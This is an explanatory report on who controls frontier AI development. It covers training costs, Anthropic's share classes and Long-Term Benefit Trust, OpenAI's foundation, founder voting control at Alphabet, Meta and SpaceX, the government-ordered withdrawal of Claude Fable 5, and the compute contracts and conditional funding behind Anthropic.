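# Who Governs AI Development: Companies, Investors, Governments and International Bodies

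## Background: the decisions that shape an AI model and who can make them

Governing AI development means deciding which advanced AI systems get built, who may use them, and when they must be switched off. Fairly few people make most of these decisions: the executives and directors of a handful of companies, some of their investors and suppliers, and officials in a few governments. Legislatures, courts, international bodies and independent scientists try to influence these decisions, with mixed success.

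The decisions mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A company that trains such models is called a frontier developer, or lab. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the better attempts. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants in this later stage. Both stages use compute, which means chips and the computing time they provide. Engineers measure training compute in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5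 × 10^26 operations.

### From universities to companies

Universities used to build many of the leading models but now build hardly any. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. Of the 95 it counted for 2025, companies working alone produced 87 (91.6%), universities working alone produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities of the past decade, each produced 26 over that decade, while OpenAI produced 19 in 2025. The list is hand-picked and not exhaustive, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model.

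Cost explains much of the shift. The record cost of a training run rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, adjusted for inflation, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $490 million to train, more than nine times its estimate for Meta's Llama 3, according to the news item *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. It forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford.

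It is hard to tell whether costs are still on that path. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. Yet the record in Poleg's chart has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. Growth may have slowed, or outsiders may no longer be able to see the most expensive runs. Stanford HAI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models, so everyone else has to estimate them. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high, so any single cost figure for a training run needs a wide margin of error.

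The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that most of the rest went to experiments. A university that raised half a billion dollars for one run would still be unable to pay for the experiments that make the run worth attempting. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That sum covers serving customers as well as research.

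Most developers that can afford this are American or Chinese. In 2025, the United States produced 50 notable models, China produced 30, and South Korea came third with 5.

| Country | Developer | Main model family | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT | 19 |
| United States | Google (including DeepMind) | Gemini | 12 |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude | 7 |
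| United States | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok | 5 |
| United States | Meta | Llama | 3 |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen | 11 |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 4 |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao | 3 |
| China | Moonshot | Kimi | 3 |
| China | Z.ai | GLM | 3 |

The gap between the two groups is wider in income than in these counts. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

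### One model from funding to withdrawal

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful case to follow because in 2026 it went through every stage of a model's life cycle, including a forced withdrawal, which happens to few models.

The first decision is whether to fund a model, and investors can refuse or attach conditions. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The title refers to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The sale took place in November, too late to fund Fable 5, and left the company about $117 billion for that model's successors, as *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported. Buying shares does not necessarily give investors much say in a company's decisions. A company can divide its stock into classes,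 each with its own voting and economic rights. Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

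Next the company needs chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Any of these cloud companies can turn down a contract. They in turn depend on chip designers, chiefly Nvidia, and on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have parent companies that own huge fleets of chips, so their main concern is that the parent company might refuse them access.

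Someone then has to commit the compute to a training run, and the company's leadership has the most freedom at this step. At Anthropic, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's newsletter, researchers run smaller experiments and the promising results go up to the people deciding the big runs, who want to reduce their uncertainty before they spend. Outsiders see little of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs."

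Developers test models during and after training, usually under their own safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models and for what the developer will do if they prove dangerous. Some governments also have institutes that evaluate models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Still, a United Nations scientific panel pointed out in July that the companies that build the models run many of the safety assessments themselves, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, who would check safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is verification, in which outsiders check that a party does what it promised, and it is much weaker than the power to stop a launch.

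The release decision is the choice to offer a trained model to the public, to selected users only, or to nobody outside the company. Anthropic has used more than one of these options for nearly the same model. In early April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organizations because it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and sensitive biology questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It released Mythos 5 at the same time, with restricted access. The two models are identical apart from the limits on Fable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve the move to a public release.

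How a developer releases a model affects how much control anyone has over it later. Developers most often offer access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. Stanford HAI found that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. The next most common choice was to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download and modify. A company can shut off an API in minutes, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

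Some customers want a model for safety-critical applications, such as weapons, power grids or medicine, where failure can kill people or disable essential services. A ministry or hospital can decline to buy the model, and the developer can prohibit the use in its terms. Disputes can also arise after the sale. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), reported that parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 amid a supply chain dispute involving Anthropic.

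Developers usually decide when to withdraw a model too, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after a government order. On June 12, three days after the launch, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The administration used an export control, a law that lets a government forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Users began to regain access the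 next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2.

### Ownership, vetoes, rules and advice

The people and bodies in this story did not all have the same kind of power.

Ownership gives the broadest control. Shareholders with votes choose directors, directors choose executives, and executives decide everything from budgets to launch dates. But shareholders' voting power doesn't always match the money they invest. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special Class F share, however much stock other people buy.

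A veto is narrower, because its holder can stop a decision but cannot make a different one in its place. In June the Commerce Department could keep Fable 5 from foreign users, but it could not make Anthropic design a better model. Some vetoes are easier to get around than others. A developer that one cloud company turns away can try a competitor, whereas a US company has no alternative when its own government refuses. Many international bodies act by consensus, which means only if no member objects, so every member has a veto.

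Rules are set in advance and apply to everybody at once. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These duties apply even to models that EU legislators had never heard of. But a fixed threshold can become outdated as more models exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A higher threshold can miss advanced models. An American export framework used 10^26 operations, and Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Companies also set rules in their safety frameworks and terms of service, though they can usually rewrite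 them.

Scientific panels and testing institutes give advice that nobody is bound to follow, unless a law attaches consequences to their findings. Soft law is only a little stronger. It consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without being legally bound. Either can change a decision if the decision-maker trusts the source or fears the embarrassment of ignoring it, but otherwise the decision-maker can ignore it without consequence.

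One organization can hold several of these powers at once. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and in November bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

### Many sellers, few deciders

Thousands of AI products are available even though a few companies make the decisions that shape AI, partly because catching up is much cheaper than leading. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Many firms can therefore afford to match last year's most advanced models, but building the next ones still requires the budgets described above.

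Many AI products run on the same model. A tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a tool for drafting contracts may have three different owners but all send their requests to one developer's API. If that developer changes what the model will answer, or takes it offline, all three products change that day, and their owners have no say in the decision. Products built on different models may still share a cloud company or a chip supplier. Marciniak (2026) therefore argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that analysts should examine the whole network of dependencies, from chips and cloud contracts to access to users, because counting models misses it.

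This influence can extend to research. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argued in 2024 that a handful of firms had spent a decade shaping careers in the field, measures of prestige at its leading conferences, and common ideas of what is cutting-edge.

Marciniak calls the result private governance, meaning that a company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. On this account, a company does not govern merely because it is large. The risk is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have nowhere to appeal. A small business that built its product on Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026 could have met most of these conditions by that weekend, although the order that cut off its access came from a government.

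## Who holds the votes inside the AI companies

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors and occasionally vote on a merger or a change to the charter, the document that sets out the rights each share carries. They rarely vote on what the company builds. The directors can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Anyone who wants to change a model by voting therefore has to win the election of directors and then a vote of the board.

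Shareholders can usually vote all their shares on each open board seat, so a holder with 50.1% of the votes can fill every one of them. A company can change this in its charter by giving some shares extra votes or by reserving particular seats for one class of stock.

None of the five leading American AI developers is governed like a typical large listed company. At such a company, thousands of funds and individuals hold the votes and nobody has a majority, so executives must at least keep the biggest funds satisfied.

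### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion from the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In its registration statement, Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel". Two of its five classes of common stock consist of a single share each, and three carry no claim on profits.

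| Class | Who holds it | Power in general shareholder votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None; votes only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
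| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None; elects a majority of the board separately | No |

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, though Anthropic considers it "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

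The founders' majority follows from simple arithmetic. Let A be the number of votes that all the Class A shares carry together, and F the number that the founder share carries. The charter sets F at 50.1% of the total:

F = 0.501 × (A + F), so F = 0.501A / 0.499 ≈ 1.004A

The charter gives the Founder LLC 50.1% of all outstanding votes, whether or not the others are cast. Even if every Class A holder voted against it, the LLC would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The real margin would be wider, because many small shareholders never vote. If holders of 80% of the Class A shares took part, the LLC would have about 56% of the votes cast. The founders can vote their own Class A stock in addition.

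Selling more stock does not give outsiders more say, because Class F grows in step with Class A. In a filing quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

Share ownership is distributed quite differently from votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth of the stock. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all of it without general votes. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't vote its shares but could sell them to someone who would be able to. Both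 companies also have leverage through their supply contracts.

### The trust and the seventh seat

The founders have enough votes to choose the directors elected by the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four through its Class T share. According to Zinner, it has held the rights to do so since February 2026.

Anthropic set up the trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, though one seat was vacant when it filed the prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly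 by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the warning would give the trust time to act through its directors.

The trust does not have a secure majority on the seven-seat board, because it elects three directors directly but only nominates a fourth (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Nobody can appoint or remove that fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic, in which one holder or group has most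 of the votes.

If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, they would need the votes of four directors, and they can replace only three at will. If the director in the seventh seat sided with Amodei, the trustees could not replace that person without the nominating committee's permission, which the founders would probably refuse. The founders can choose three directors, but they cannot fill the seventh seat unless the trust nominates someone. The person already in that seat may therefore decide the outcome. The directors also owe their duties to the company, and may disagree with whoever appointed them.

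A vacancy can also change the balance of votes. A director appointed by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty when loops wrote in early October. The trust was entitled to a majority, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, whom the trust was supposed to oversee, could break ties.

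The listing also ended outside investors' right to elect a director separately. Before it, holders of common stock elected two directors, the Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred stock, a class for investors, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote, which the founders control, now decides all three seats.

### When founders disagree, leave or side with staff

The Founder LLC votes as a bloc only if a majority of its members agree, currently four of seven. Those four would together own around 6% of the company's stock. If no majority forms, the founder share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that wins 60% of the Class A votes passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

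Dario Amodei would have extra weight in such a deadlock because he can vote the shares of two charities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two irrevocable proxies attached to the filing give him this power. Those votes hardly matter while the founders agree, but in a deadlock they would help determine the Class A split that the founder share follows.

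The founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full 50.1%, however few members are left. With three founders remaining, two could form the majority and control the general vote. They wouldn't need to keep most of their Anthropic stock, since each founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say, according to Lichtenberg.

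After the founder share lapses, Class A holders alone would elect three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also thinks that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The current trustees' backgrounds partly support his view, since all have run or advised serious institutions but none made a career in AI safety research. They are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

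Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders, while they remain, to overrule the trust if the employees join them, though neither group can do so alone. On this reading, the trustees are safe from the founders as long as employees trust the trustees more than the founders, or at least want to avoid a conflict. Employees vote through Class E stock, which gives them a say only on specified protections. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

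It isn't clear how independent a check the employees would be, since the founders run the company that employs them. According to Rijo, employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, so anyone who does so in protest gives up the vote.

In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and pointed to one key difference: a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. Outside investors used to be able to do this on their own, but no coalition of outsiders can now reach even a simple majority in a general vote.

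### OpenAI's foundation

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft owned slightly more, about 27%, when the business converted, but its larger stake did not give it the right to choose the board.

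State officials shaped these terms because American charities answer to state attorneys general. OpenAI needed California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object to the conversion, and both set conditions. California's attorney general recorded the foundation's power over directors in a memorandum of understanding, which also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures, up to halting a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions are largely the same. When directors of the business decide safety or security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

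On paper, the foundation has more control over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic, because it can replace the whole board without anyone's consent. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are judging themselves when they assess its performance. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

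OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between its foundation's board and its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Delaware had asked the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the commercial board, and with Christiano it does.

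The conditions can also change. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The foundation's power therefore depends partly on how future attorneys general would respond.

### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other three large American developers belong to companies where founders hold power through stock with extra votes, and no trust or foundation chooses directors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both have founder stock with ten votes per share alongside ordinary stock with one. Holders of the ten-vote stock have a majority once it makes up more than one eleventh of all voting shares, so 9.1% of the shares can be enough to control the company.

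Ten-vote shares protect founders' control less securely than Anthropic's arrangement does. The founders' share of the vote falls whenever the company issues more one-vote stock or they sell their shares, whereas at Anthropic it stays at 50.1%. Google's founders addressed this problem in 2014 by creating a third class of shares with no votes, which the company can issue to staff and investors without weakening anyone's control.

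Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Neither has been an executive since 2019, so Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that they can replace. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the majority of the votes and is both chief executive and chairman. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. The proposals have failed, even though most of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control have gone in favor.

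xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and has voting control. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) mentions SpaceX and Meta among the companies that give founders extra votes.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can remove the directors | Who can remove the people who choose the directors |
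|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The trust for three seats; the founder share for three; the trust and the nominating committee jointly for one | Trustees choose their own successors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading; the founder share lapses when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| OpenAI | A majority of the commercial board | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | The foundation's board chooses its own members, under the supervision of two state attorneys general |
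| Alphabet | A majority of the board | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Nobody, while they keep enough ten-vote stock |
| Meta | The board in law; in practice only with Zuckerberg's acceptance | Zuckerberg | Nobody, while he keeps enough ten-vote stock |
| SpaceX, including xAI | The board in law; in practice only with Musk's acceptance | Musk | Nobody, while he keeps voting control |

If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, he could soon use his votes to replace the directors with others who would reinstate him. OpenAI's chief executive does not have that voting power, but he returned within days of being dismissed.

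### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman, and they did not need any investor's consent. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

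Nobody had a legal means of reversing the vote, but the board came under pressure to do so. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since a sale of employees' shares at a high valuation was pending. Investors also pushed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, he and the board agreed on his return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

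The board's formal power worked exactly as the documents described, but the directors gave way because they were likely to be left in control of a company with almost no staff. A frontier developer's value lies largely in people who can resign and compute it rents from others, and a board cannot control either by voting.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. A board that could point to a specific hazard might keep more staff support than one that gave a vague reason and declined to elaborate. There is no case to compare, because no frontier developer's board has yet dismissed a chief executive over a release.

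At OpenAI, employees had to threaten to quit to get their way. Anthropic's employees have a small formal role, and Mowshowitz's override would let founders and staff, the same two groups that prevailed at OpenAI, defeat the trust by voting. Anthropic may have made a future crisis more orderly, but it has also made it easier for the executives' side to win.

### Whom the structures protect

Critics argue that these arrangements mainly protect founders. Weinberg and Pau's sources described the plan for extra votes at Anthropic as a way to insulate Amodei and the other co-founders from outside shareholder pressure. Founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character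 of those individuals." Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority."

The stated mission is also hard to enforce. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and the company has wide freedom to decide what counts as success. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people inside what she calls the Silicon Valley bubble would ask the right questions about it. She expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, so being affected by the company's models does not give someone the right to bring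 such a suit.

The companies reply that shareholders are the greater danger to the mission. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Gadinis is skeptical of the trust's reach but gives an example that supports the company's argument. When Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, his bid was so far above advisers' valuations of the company that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests, and at Anthropic no bidder could win a shareholder vote without the founders' support.

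Investors seem willing to accept the terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of companies that were already the most promising can demand votes that other founders can't get.

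The reply is strongest when the threat is a hostile buyer or a fund impatient for profits, but it does little to answer the worry about the founders themselves. The same share protects a founder whether or not they would give up revenue for safety. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial motive, but people can also want to win a race or to be the ones who decide. The trust is meant to correct the founders if their judgment goes wrong, so the seventh seat, and the power of founders and employees to override the trust, matter more than the 50.1%.

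Going public gives outsiders one new advantage, which is pressure on the company to disclose. Gadinis thinks this pressure could be as powerful as anything in the corporate structure, since investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. There is already a small example. In early October loops complained that the trust's governing agreement was secret and urged Anthropic to publish it. On October 26 the company filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement, where anyone can read them.

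## What investors and chip suppliers can decide

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but cannot vote on who sits on its board. At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Any influence they have comes mainly from contracts. They rent chips to Anthropic, sell its models to their cloud customers, and have promised it more money if it meets certain conditions.

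A contract gives narrower power than a vote. Amazon can hold back money until Anthropic meets a target, or insist on payment for computers that sit idle, but it can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive or order it to build a new model.

### Money with conditions

In March 2026 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in addition to the shares it was buying. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030 if its revenue over the preceding twelve months has reached agreed targets and it meets conditions tied to certain compute contracts with other companies (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). If revenue falls short, Google can defer the funding. Anthropic reports that it has exceeded the targets in the past.

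Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. The chip designer AMD likewise promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips.

These terms reward growth. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons loses sales, and if that took its revenue below target, Google could delay its funding just when the developer needed it. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is because they don't know how high the targets are. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out both Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity figures. US securities rules let companies do this for private details they consider immaterial.

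The listing removed some of these conditions. In a private sale alongside the listing, seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm. Five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward their earlier promises, so Anthropic received that $12.5 billion in cash without having to meet the conditions attached to it. Google can now withhold only $10 billion, down from $20 billion.

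Amazon could become a much larger owner. It holds notes, a form of loan, that would raise its stake to 23.6% if they all became shares. A contract stops the conversion at 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing. (Its reported stake of 14.6% is already higher, so the contract presumably counts shares differently.)

### Bills that come due regardless

Anthropic has signed commitments worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That sum mixes minimum payments with upper limits and with contracts that either side can end early. These are the largest commitments with published terms:

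| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
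| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Broadcom (chip lease) | $125.2 billion | Five years | Not disclosed in full; a default can make much of the rent due at once |

The first three contracts set minimums totaling $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. That is half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could use the chips to serve customers, but it could not return them. These contracts would make a slowdown expensive even if no supplier objected to it.

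The SpaceXAI contracts carry the opposite risk, that the supplier could leave. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, is also a competitor. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly bill for all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. From early 2027, SpaceXAI could end that supply with three months' notice, without a regulator's approval or a vote at Anthropic, but it would lose one of the largest rental contracts in the industry.

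Suppliers can also limit what they provide without refusing entirely. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested." These companies also control a growing share of Anthropic's sales. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud company keeps a fee and can see what Anthropic charges.

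Much less is public about OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally of signed compute contracts, attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI. Most of that is under contracts with no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI could cancel.

### When the rent goes unpaid

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases them to Anthropic. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom a note instead of cash when a quarterly payment is due. The note carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of deferred rent grows to about $1.09 billion in a year, or $1.14 billion at the higher rate.

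The loan offers limited protection in a crisis. Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that some defaults would make much of the remaining rent due at once, and that Anthropic could then use only part of the loan. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how other chips reach Anthropic through a chain of companies. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created for this one deal. The company buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. If a sale raises too little, Broadcom must make up the shortfall on $30 billion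 of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The investors who lent the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last.

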